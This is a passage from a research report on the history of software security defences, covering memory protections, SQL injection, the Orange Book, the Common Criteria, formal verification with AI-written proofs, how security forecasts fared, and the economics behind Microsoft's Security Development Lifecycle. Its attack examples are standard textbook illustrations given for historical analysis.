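**Non-executable memory** stops the processor from running instructions stored in areas meant for data. Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a version for the Linux stack in 1997. A few months later he showed how to bypass it by pointing the return address at code already in the program. Microsoft turned on a broader version for Windows' own components in Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004.

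**Stack canaries** are unpredictable numbers that the compiler places between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, so the program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if it has changed. StackGuard introduced the method in January 1998. The method fails against an attacker who can write directly to a chosen address or read the canary first. Microsoft compiled Service Pack 2 with its own version, and the widely used GNU compiler gained one in 2006.

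**Address randomisation** moves code and data to new positions each time a program starts, so that an attacker does not know which address to use. The PaX Team released it in 2001, and Windows Vista brought it to ordinary users in January 2007. With 16 bits of randomness, which was typical of 32-bit machines, there are 65,536 possible positions, few enough for an attacker to try them all. An attacker can find the right position faster from a leaked address, because everything in a region usually moves together.

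Early deployments were also incomplete. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues found in *SoK* that most Linux distributions randomised the position of shared libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, because moving it slowed 32-bit programs by about 10% on average. Ubuntu, one of the most popular distributions, made full randomisation the default on 64-bit PCs in 2016.

**Control-flow integrity** checks that a computed address is a legitimate destination before the program jumps to it. Researchers published it in 2005, and Microsoft built a coarse version into Windows 10 in 2015.

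**Memory tagging** gives each small block of memory a tag and puts the same tag in any pointer to that block. The processor stops the program if the two tags differ. The design that the chip company Arm announced in 2018 has 16 possible tags, so a pointer with a random tag has a one in 16 chance of matching. The system can change a block's tag when a program gives the memory back, so tagging also catches use-after-free errors, in which the program keeps using that memory. Apple turned tagging on for the core of its newest iPhones in September 2025, but most devices still lack it.

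**Memory-safe languages** prevent memory errors instead of catching their effects. Java did this in 1995, but it reclaims unused memory while the program runs, which made it poorly suited to operating systems and browsers. Rust, which Mozilla announced in 2010, does most of the checking in the compiler and avoids that run-time work. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google was adding slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++ to its own Android code.

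### What happened to the errors

Most of these defences leave the errors in place and make them harder to exploit. Van der Veen's group found that reports of memory errors had been falling since 2007, but the number of exploits had not. Memory-safety errors have historically made up roughly 70% of vulnerabilities at Microsoft. *The Bug That Won't Die*, a personal blog post on nazquadri.dev, repeats this figure, and Vander Stoep uses it as the industry norm.

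Android is the clearest case of a large producer sharply reducing its memory-safety vulnerabilities. It had 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without first replacing the old code.

Vander Stoep also compares the density of errors. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in its historical C and C++ code. The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single vulnerability, but even the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million, is some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. A stronger objection to the comparison is that people have searched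 the C and C++ code for much longer.

Differences in reporting have the opposite effect. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing counts of published vulnerabilities, because the two communities treat potential memory errors in libraries differently. Rust programmers generally report a library as vulnerable if safe code could use it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does so, while C programmers would often blame whoever called the library incorrectly. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs even in Rust's own standard library, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger.

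Memory bugs remain common in Chrome, which is still largely written in C++. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, counted 163 memory-corruption and 125 use-after-free flaws among the 353 fixed in a single October 2026 release. If the two groups do not overlap, as the headline implies, they make up 82% of the total. The count is high partly because the search was more thorough. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to find and patch Chrome's flaws. Even so, more than 50 years after Anderson's panel described the problem, Google had largely brought it under control in Android but not in Chrome.

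### SQL injection

Memory-safety bugs had no easy and complete fix for most of their history, which might explain why defences against them took so long to become standard. But SQL injection did have such a fix, and it still took about two decades to go away.

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a visitor by pasting what they typed into a command:

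```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Anna'
```

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the database returns every user. The hacker magazine *Phrack* described attacks of this kind in December 1998.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it inserts the text, so nothing the visitor types can change that structure. Java programmers could write such queries from 1997, before the attack was widely known.

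David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. It took another decade of breaches to produce better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. That suggests the defences became standard in about 2020, although the research organisation MITRE still ranked SQL injection third in its 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. That list covers all kinds of software, including small products whose makers may never have adopted these defaults.

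The main reason for the delay was the number of people who had to act. Microsoft could add canaries to Windows by recompiling it, without rewriting each function. To adopt parameterised queries, however, each website's programmers had to find and rewrite every database command they had built by pasting text together. Szekeres and colleagues report that most industry experts consider a defence impractical if it requires changes to source code, and that even a small amount of manual work makes it too expensive. They were writing about memory errors, but the point applies at least as well to websites, many of which had no security staff.

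The tools also encouraged the unsafe method. The standard functions for using the MySQL database from PHP, then the most popular language for websites, had no parameterised queries until 2004. The old functions remained in the language until December 2015, and tutorials continued to teach them. Many programmers relied on a partial fix, adding a special character before each quotation mark in the visitor's text. This usually worked when they remembered to do it, but a site that protected 99% of its 500 queries still had five vulnerable ones. The problem receded as web frameworks made the safe method easier by generating the queries for the programmer.

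### The median and what it depends on

The dates for standard practice below are again estimates. For the memory defences, each is the release date of the first version of Windows, or of Ubuntu for full randomisation, that had the defence on by default for at least the system's own programs. The last column shows the time since the attack was first publicly described, in 1972 for memory errors and 1998 for SQL injection.

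| Defence | First published | Standard practice (estimate) | Lag in years | Years from first description of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 1998 | 2004 | 6 | 32 |
| Address randomisation, partial | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 35 |
| Non-executable memory | 1997 | 2004 | 7 | 32 |
| Control-flow integrity, coarse | 2005 | 2015 | 10 | 43 |
| Address randomisation, full | 2001 | 2016 | 15 | 44 |
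| Parameterised queries | 1998, as a defence | About 2020 | 22 | 22 |
| Memory tagging | 2018 | Not yet | 8 so far | 54 so far |
| Rust and similar languages | 2010 | Not yet | 16 so far | 54 so far |

The six completed lags range from 6 to 22 years, with a median of 8.5. The practices compared earlier, such as code review, intrusion detection, fuzzing and sandboxing, were slower. The 11 that became standard took 7 to 36 years, with a median of 20, using the midpoint of each estimated period. The median for all 17 is 15 years, and the middle half fall between 8.5 and 23.5. This median looks close to Redwine and Riddle's 17 years, but they used different start and end points, so the similarity does not confirm either number.

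The measured lag depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first description of the attack raises the median for the six completed defences from 8.5 years to 33.5. Even the date a defence first appeared is debatable. Karger and Schell recalled in 2002 that Multics, in use from 1969, already had hardware that could prevent data from being run as code. Counting from 1969, non-executable memory took 35 years to become standard instead of 7. Shaw found the same difficulty in Redwine and Riddle's model, where the start of basic research is very hard to identify.

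The end point is no more certain, because it depends on which system is counted. OpenBSD, a small, free operating system with an unusually strong focus on security, had non-executable memory, canaries and partial randomisation on by default by the end of 2003, which would cut the three lags to 6, 5 and 2 years. At the other extreme, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in *SoK* that modern accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs still lack basic memory protections that have been standard on ordinary processors for more than two decades. On that hardware, the lag for non-executable memory is 29 years so far.

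Errors in the dates matter much less than these choices. Van der Veen's group gives two dates for StackGuard, a year apart, and using the later one would change only one lag, by one year.

### Defences that never spread

The median excludes defences that never became standard, because they have no lag to measure. This survivorship bias makes adoption look faster and more certain than it was. In about 2013, Szekeres and colleagues compared 14 memory defences, only four of which were then in general use. The average program slowdown was roughly 0% for those four and ranged from 5% to 116% for the other ten, several of which also failed to work with existing software. The researchers concluded that defences that slow programs by more than about 10% rarely gain wide adoption.

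In 2013, lags could be calculated only for the defences that had spread quickly. Full address randomisation and control-flow integrity were among the ten that had not yet spread, and their lags turned out to be 15 and 10 years. Other defences may also spread late. If memory tagging takes at least 15 years, as Rust and similar languages already have, the median for the eight defences in the table will rise from 8.5 years to 12.5.

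Six of the methods that Szekeres and colleagues compared, including full bounds checking for C programs, have not become a default in any major operating system. Adding them to the table makes 14 defences, of which six have become standard. Because that is fewer than half, the group has no median lag yet. A forecaster who uses 8.5 or 15 years for a new defence is therefore assuming that it will eventually become standard.

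## Predictions about software assurance and how they turned out

The US Defense Department made the same assumption in 1983. Its Orange Book graded the security of computer systems in ascending classes, and the department expected manufacturers to move up through them as customers demanded more security. No other episode in software comes as close to a forecast in stages. It also bears directly on the last step of the three-stage claim, because the upper classes required increasingly close examination of a system's internals, and the highest required proof.

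### The classes and the expected climb

An office of the National Security Agency (NSA), later named the National Computer Security Center, produced the criteria. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the office's chief scientist, Schaefer, describes an early dispute over their form. Some contributors wanted developers to choose each product's requirements from a menu to suit its intended use. Roger Schell, who had helped break into Multics and was by then the centre's deputy director, wanted a short ranked list because the officials who bought computers were experts in purchasing, not security. Schell won, and a colleague modelled the labels on bond ratings, from D at the bottom to A at the top.

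The largest step in the ranking is from C to B. In a C system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. A B system also gives each file a label such as Secret and each user a clearance, and it enforces two rules that owners cannot waive. If L(p) is the level at which a user's program is running and L(f) is the level of a file, the program may:

- read the file only if L(p) ≥ L(f)
- write to the file only if L(p) ≤ L(f)

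The read rule is familiar. Without the write rule, a program with a hidden purpose, run by a cleared user, could copy Top Secret material into a file that anyone can open. Specialists call these rules mandatory access control.

A draft of May 1982 gave an existing or planned system as an example of almost every class:

| Class | Main requirement | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that fail the higher classes) | – |
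| C1 | Users log in and control access to their own files | Unix |
| C2 | An audit log also makes each person accountable | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules for a defined set of users and files | A modified version of GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory rules for everything users can reach, and a search for covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | A component that meets the requirements for a reference monitor | The planned rebuild of Multics |
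| A1 | A proof that the design obeys a mathematical model of the rules | SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer |
| A2 | A proof that extends to the program code | None |

A covert channel passes information in a way the rules overlook. For example, a Top Secret program could fill and empty a disk in a pattern that a Secret program can detect. The final version omitted the examples and A2, which the authors considered well beyond what anyone could then build.

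Lipner, who reviewed the drafts, reports that the centre expected manufacturers to get their existing products through C2 quickly and then add the labels needed for B1, which staff called "mandatory access control training wheels". Meanwhile, manufacturers would start the real work of building systems for B2 to A1. The plan relied on ordinary businesses wanting mandatory controls too. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer (not the James Anderson of the 1972 panel), explains in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) that the Defense Department thought it paid so much for secure computers because few others bought them, and hoped a common standard would enlarge the market.

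### Where the manufacturers stopped

By 1990 the centre had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had reached B1. Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above, and both came from projects the government had funded before the criteria existed. Lipner reports 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, of which 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. These totals overstate the number of different products evaluated because they include repeat evaluations of new versions. After the centre turned its attention to C2, nobody started a new system aimed at B2 or higher.

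The main cause was a lack of customers. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few people wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers, but gave it to a consulting company instead of marketing it. The government's purchasing rules made things worse. After Multics received its B2 rating, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, arguing that the requirement was anticompetitive because only one product qualified. Other offices demanded A1 for systems that needed only B1, and at least one demanded A2.

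According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, the evaluations could also take two or three years, so the products on the approved list were always obsolete. Evaluators and manufacturers spent much of that time arguing about wording. They had to agree, for example, on whether the channels through which programs exchange messages counted as "named objects", which a C2 system had to control and log. The centre treated each answer as a kind of case law. In Schaefer's experience, the answers always seemed to add requirements, a pattern people called "criteria creep". Manufacturers also hired staff to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

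Some of the 1982 draft's examples did not qualify for the classes they were meant to illustrate. RACF, an example for C2, received only a C1 rating in 1984. Lipner recalls that the problem was that RACF did not clear data from deleted files before reusing the storage. Schaefer instead recalls that IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off the audit log. In both accounts, IBM was trying to keep its customers' machines fast. KVM, which the draft listed alongside SCOMP as a candidate for A1, would have received a D because its security kernel could not tell apart people sharing one virtual machine.

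People who tried mandatory controls often found them unworkable. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, gave each new file the highest label of any file its author had opened in that session. Only people who could open all of those files could open the new one, which often left nobody but the author. In a later Navy experiment with a message system, a strict version of the rules proved almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs, but every exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the rules guaranteed anything. Schaefer could not even persuade the centre's director and most of its office chiefs to use the products on the centre's own list.

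### The retreat to C2 and the Common Criteria

In the late 1980s the centre set a lower goal and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This had a late effect, with the centre completing 17 evaluations in 1994 alone, compared with 20 in the seven years to the end of 1990. But a rating could mean very little. Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that the C2 rating of Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable disks.

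Other countries had set up their own schemes, and by the end of the 1990s the US and its allies had replaced them with the Common Criteria. Under this system, a manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product against a list of requirements for that type of product, so it has a reason to look for a lenient laboratory. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) examined the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal advertised as having passed such an evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and use a paperclip to tap a line that carried customers' PINs unencrypted. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had certified the result.

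Even a rigorous evaluation could leave out software that a device's security depended on. Murdoch and colleagues also describe the IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' cryptographic keys and had passed the highest level of a related US standard. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors, but the evaluation had not covered the banking software that controlled what the device would do with its keys. Those keys were 112 bits long, in two halves of 56 bits. For compatibility with older equipment, the device could also generate 56-bit keys. An attacker could find two of these, each by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, and present them as the halves of a single 112-bit key. The device accepted this key and would encrypt its most valuable keys with it, so the attacker could read them all. The attack needed about 2⁵⁷ trials instead of about 2¹¹², and in 2001 it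 took two days.

By 2005, some national schemes doubted that the Common Criteria worked. Independent researchers had shown that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others", in Lipner's words. The members eventually concluded that detailed product examinations, and the design documents they required, brought no benefit, so they moved to short lists of features and tests. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost, and Britain withdrew as a sponsor in 2019.

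This is evidence against the idea that inspection will spread because a government certifies it, but weaker evidence against inspection itself. The laboratories mostly checked documents that manufacturers had written for them, while static analysers were finding large numbers of real errors in source code in the same years.

### The case that the Orange Book raised the floor

Most major manufacturers had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and Lipner notes that the features C2 required, such as access controls that file owners can set, are common today. Schaefer reports that the evaluations of Multics and SCOMP found technical problems, which the developers corrected. He also thinks the criteria encouraged research, because manufacturers would not have built secure systems without a published standard.

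It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway, and Lipner leaves the question open. Businesses with many users on one machine needed logins and file permissions regardless of what the Defense Department wanted. Lipner judges that the criteria did more harm than good, partly because they led researchers and manufacturers to work on features that customers never used.

Mandatory access control eventually reached the public through Android phones, which have enforced it since 2014 using SELinux, a Linux security extension. It confines apps and system programs rather than protecting classified documents, and phone owners rarely know it exists. The centre was right that ordinary computers would benefit from rules their users could not waive, but it was wrong about the date by roughly 25 years and about why anyone would want such rules.

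### Proving programs correct

Class A1 depended on formal verification. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had published the basic method for proving programs correct in 1967 and 1969. It can be applied to a short loop in C, where `a` has room for 100 numbers, in positions 0 to 99:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = 7;
```

Suppose that 0 ≤ n ≤ 100. To prove that the loop never writes outside `a`, the prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

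1. At the start i = 0, so the invariant is true.
2. The loop continues only if i < n. Adding 1 to i therefore leaves it no larger than n, and the invariant is still true.
3. Each write happens when 0 ≤ i < n ≤ 100, so i is between 0 and 99.

The proof covers every value of n that its starting assumption allows, while testing could check only one at a time. But if another part of the program breaks that assumption by setting n to 101, the loop overwrites whatever comes after `a`, even though the proof is still valid.

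In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that proofs of program correctness would never play the role in software that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read its proof, simplified it and used it elsewhere. They argued that nobody would do that for thousands of lines of tedious reasoning about a payroll system. Real programs also change constantly, which invalidates their proofs, and a full specification may be as complicated as the program. In the same year Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a research contractor, wrote the report on which the Orange Book's classes were based. Her top level required proofs about the machine code, which she warned was more than anyone could expect of verification in the 1980s.

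Hoare asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable without proof. He recalled that twenty years earlier, people could reasonably have predicted that unreliability would severely limit program size. Instead, programs had grown enormously and mostly worked. Hoare credited ordinary engineering, including design reviews, well-chosen tests, fixing errors in products already in use, and extra checks inside programs.

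That answer explains reliability better than it explains security. *Assurance and Sustainability* gives a rule of thumb from studies of large systems: after t hours of testing, the rate of failures is about k/t for some constant k. A million hours without a failure therefore takes on the order of a million hours of testing, which a product with millions of users soon accumulates. But an attacker needs only the errors that everyone else has missed. Ross Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which shows itself about once in a billion hours:

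- An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours a year finds 10⁶ × 10⁴ / 10⁹ = 10 bugs.
- A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds 100,000 of them.
- The defender has a 10% chance of having found any particular one of the attacker's bugs, and about one chance in 10 billion of having found all ten.

Real bugs are less independent than this, so a single defence such as a stack canary can protect against many of them. But the arithmetic shows why security specialists still wanted proofs after most of the software industry had found it could manage without them. Hoare's paper appeared in the same year as Aleph One's instructions for exploiting buffer overflows.

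### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Computers eventually came to check the proofs instead of people. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, and a person has to trust only its small core. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks from 2005: a proof of the four-colour theorem in about 60,000 lines, and CompCert, a realistic C compiler proved correct.

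Verification still took enormous effort. seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) whose developers announced its verification in 2009, has 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Changing verified programs was also as troublesome as De Millo and his co-authors had predicted. Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof assistant, notes that Microsoft caught thousands of defects with an automatic solver called Z3, but that minor edits broke proofs about whole programs.

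Language models changed the economics of formal verification. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. His main argument was that a model's mistakes in writing proofs do not matter, because the proof checker rejects them and makes the model try again. He also expected demand for proofs to grow as AI wrote more of the code.

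Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries came from Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), so each already had fuzzing tests. The team automatically converted these tests into mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail with a memory error.

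OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, too many for a person to read through. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML-parsing library. In 1979 Nibaldi had judged such proofs about machine code to be beyond reach, although her top level also required verified hardware.

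A proof that a program cannot crash does not rule out other kinds of error. Accepting an empty password, for example, does not make a program crash, so the proof will not reveal it. Such errors are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they break rules, usually implicit, about how the software should behave. To prove that a program has none, someone has to write those rules down. This is possible where a public standard exists, and Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows its published specification. Most programs have no such document. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and assumptions.

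### Wrong or early

Every dated prediction that software makers would prove their programs correct was wrong. The Orange Book predicted that verified systems would be on ordinary manufacturers' lists within a few years, which was far off, since there were only four evaluations at A1 in 15 years. The prediction without a date is still open. Formal verification has spread to a few specialised areas, such as cryptographic code and chip design, though the 123 libraries came from a single project. The adoption lag since Hoare's 1969 paper is 57 years so far.

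Calling the forecasts of the 1970s "early" would give the forecasters too much credit, although the word may turn out to be fair. They expected better methods and better-trained programmers to make proof affordable. Instead, a machine that writes proofs made it affordable, and nobody could have used the progress of verification up to 1979, or even up to seL4, to predict when that machine would arrive.

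Their critics' predictions were more accurate, though partly for reasons that no longer hold. De Millo and his co-authors were right about the role of proof in software for more than four decades. Two of their objections have weakened, because machines now check the proofs and can increasingly redo them when a program changes. Specifying what a program should do is still difficult.

### Shorter predictions

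On 11 June 2003 the research company Gartner announced that intrusion detection systems were "a market failure" and would be obsolete by 2005. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, lists the company's four reasons: false alarms and missed attacks, the burden of constant monitoring, the labour of responding to incidents, and an inability to keep up with traffic above 600 megabits per second. Gartner advised customers to buy good firewalls instead. eWeek's *IDS* reports that vendors protested, and a year later iTnews' *IDS and Gartner* reported that people had nicknamed the announcement the "IDS is Dead" report.

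By September 2003 Gartner was making a milder prediction, reproduced by the security blog TaoSecurity (2003), that by 2006 "most enterprises will perform intrusion detection as part of firewall processing". A later forecast, quoted on the Snort mailing list, was that vendors that had not added the ability to block attacks by the end of 2004 would "not be viable providers beyond the end of 2005 (0.9 probability)". Few security forecasts are so explicit, but "viable" was not defined, and any vendor could exempt itself by adding the feature.

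Intrusion detection did not become obsolete. Gartner was still publishing a buyer's guide to it 14 years after the deadline. In that guide, *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, Lawson and Watts (2019) wrote that "firewalls are absorbing IDPS on the perimeter", meaning at the edge of a company's network. Gartner was therefore right in 2003 about the direction of change, but the change it expected by 2006 was still going on in 2019. Its complaints about false alarms were also fair, but customers put up with the false alarms because they had no better way to watch their networks.

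Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in January 2004, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." One remedy he had in mind was to make the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, a computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day, which is enough for an ordinary person but too few for a spammer to make money. The scheme needed mail providers worldwide to adopt it, and spammers were already sending from other people's hijacked computers. Filters made spam tolerable instead. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam still made up almost half of all email in 2024.

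A month after his promise about spam, Gates predicted that "people are going to rely less and less on passwords". This has begun to come true as phones and websites offer passkeys, which replace the password with a key stored on the user's device. But he gave no date, and most people still had many passwords more than 20 years later.

Other predictions held up well. Ware's task force wrote in 1970 that "it is to be expected that the average commercial software will not provide" the controls that classified data required. More than 30 years later, Schaefer complained that almost nothing on the market matched Multics at B2. Schneier wrote in 2001 that the Common Criteria was a great idea but that nobody should expect it to work "except in a few isolated areas", because a standard cannot be both general enough for all products and specific enough to secure one of them. Nineteen years later,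 *Assurance and Sustainability* similarly found limited success in specialised markets such as smartcards.

The most precise successful prediction concerned SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. It is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, used the best published attack and the falling price of computing to estimate that finding such a pair would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Organised criminals would be able to afford it by 2018. Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first pair in February 2017.

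### Which kinds of prediction failed

| Prediction | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ware: ordinary commercial software will lack the controls that secrets require | 1970 | Held | Few customers asked for them |
| Unreliability will limit the size of programs, as Hoare recalled | 1970s | Failed | Reviews, testing and mass use worked well enough |
| De Millo and co-authors: proof will not do for software what it does for mathematics | 1979 | Held so far | Cost, constant change and missing specifications |
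| Nibaldi: proofs about machine code are beyond the 1980s | 1979 | Held | The work was too laborious until AI could do it |
| Orange Book authors: manufacturers will move from C2 to B1 and on to A1 | 1983 | Failed | Little demand, slow evaluations, unpopular controls |
| Schneier: the Common Criteria will work only in isolated areas | 2001 | Held | General standards fit few products well |
| Gartner: intrusion detection will be obsolete by 2005 | 2003 | Failed | Customers had no better substitute |
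| Gartner: most companies will detect intrusions in firewalls by 2006 | 2003 | Right direction, many years late | Replacement was gradual |
| Gates: spam will be solved in two years | 2004 | Failed | The remedy needed nearly everyone to adopt it |
| Gates: people will rely less on passwords | 2004 | Right direction, no date to check | Every website had to change |
| Walker: criminals will be able to afford a SHA-1 attack by 2018 | 2012 | Held | The cost followed a measured trend |
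| Kleppmann: AI will make formal verification mainstream | 2025 | Open | Proofs are cheap, but specifications are not |

These 12 predictions are not a random sample. People remember confident predictions that went badly wrong, and a search for successes turns up the ones their authors like to quote, so the number in each group is weak evidence of how often security experts are right.

Three of the four clear failures in the table were predictions that many customers or organisations would change what they bought or used within a few years. In each case the forecaster correctly identified a technical weakness or remedy, then assumed that people would act on it. The three-stage claim is the same kind of prediction, but it usually doesn't include a date.

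Four of the five correct predictions were that something would not happen or would stay confined to a niche. These deserve less credit than they seem to, because most new practices spread slowly. Of the 17 software security practices with a completed adoption lag, only about a quarter became standard within eight and a half years of first publication. Someone who predicted for every practice that it would not become standard within eight years would have been right about three times in four without knowing anything about security.

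Walker's forecast is the only one in the table that correctly predicted when something new would happen. He had a published attack and a known amount of computation to work from, the price of computing had been falling steadily for decades, and only one team had to act for the forecast to come true. Forecasts of when a defence will become standard have none of these advantages.

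## What made software makers adopt security practices, and what presses on AI developers

Several of the failed forecasts assumed that someone would pay to fix a known weakness. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson explained that this often doesn't happen because the people who could protect a system are often not the people who suffer when it fails.

One of his examples was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. People have even less incentive to prevent attacks when the victim is a stranger. Someone might pay $100 for antivirus software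 to protect their own computer but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon.

Buyers could reward careful producers only if they could tell which ones were careful. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, but nobody sells a good car at that price. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers have the same problem, and *Assurance and Sustainability* notes that even large banks lack the experts to assess the security products they buy.

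Software makers also had a reason to ship quickly. A computing platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first company to win a large share of users may keep the market. Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly rational. Strict security could also reduce a platform's value, because it made work harder for the outside developers whose programs attracted users.

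### A vendor's calculation

Suppose a software company can pay $4 million for a defence that cuts the chance of a major attack in the next year from 30% to 10%. The expected saving is the reduction in probability, 0.2, multiplied by the loss:

| Who bears the loss | Loss from an attack | Expected saving from the defence |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $5 million | $1 million |
| Its customers | $20 million | $4 million |
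| Everyone else | $40 million | $8 million |
| Total | $65 million | $13 million |

The defence would cost $4 million and save $13 million, but the company would receive only $1 million of that saving, so it doesn't buy the defence. If customers could recognise the defence, they would pay up to $4 million more for the product, enough to change the company's decision. In a market for lemons, customers can't recognise it, so they pay nothing extra.

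Now suppose adding the defence delays the product, and the company loses $6 million in profit to a rival. The cost to the company rises to $10 million, more than it and its customers together would save. The company would buy the defence only if it also had to pay for most of the harm to strangers, or if its rivals had to accept the same delay.

### What changed at Microsoft

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, increased Microsoft's own losses from insecure software. In July 2001, Code Red infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server in less than 14 hours. Nimda followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for a different web server. In his Trustworthy Computing memo of 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing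 security problems, "we need to choose security."

The memo came before two of the worms that people often associate with it. Slammer reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes in January 2003, and Blaster spread that August. Microsoft had published patches for the flaws used by Code Red, Slammer and Blaster about four weeks to six months before each worm appeared, but many customers had not installed them.

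The new policy took developers away from product work. RCPmag's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that Microsoft sent most of its developers on a month-long security course, during which work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped. Michael Howard, a security manager at the company, told Network World that security problems had delayed the product by nine months. In the same article, an executive at another company said that written policies on secure coding usually "sit on a shelf gathering dust".

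Microsoft turned these emergency measures into a permanent process called the Security Development Lifecycle. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior leaders approved it about two years after the memo. One of the people who briefed them was Steve Lipner, the earlier reviewer of the Orange Book. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe what it required:

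- During design, each team listed what its component had to protect and how an attacker might reach it. Microsoft's security specialists considered this the most valuable step.
- During programming, the team ran static analysis and fuzzing tools, and trained developers reviewed the code.
- Once the product was ready for public testing, the team reviewed the code again, including old code that nobody had changed.
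- Two to six months before completion, a central security team outside the product group carried out a final review.

Engineers also had to take security training every year. The policy covered software that handled personal information, went to organisations or connected to a network, so it exempted almost nothing except games for young children. Howard said in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that the process was "absolutely mandatory" and that Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had ordered it.

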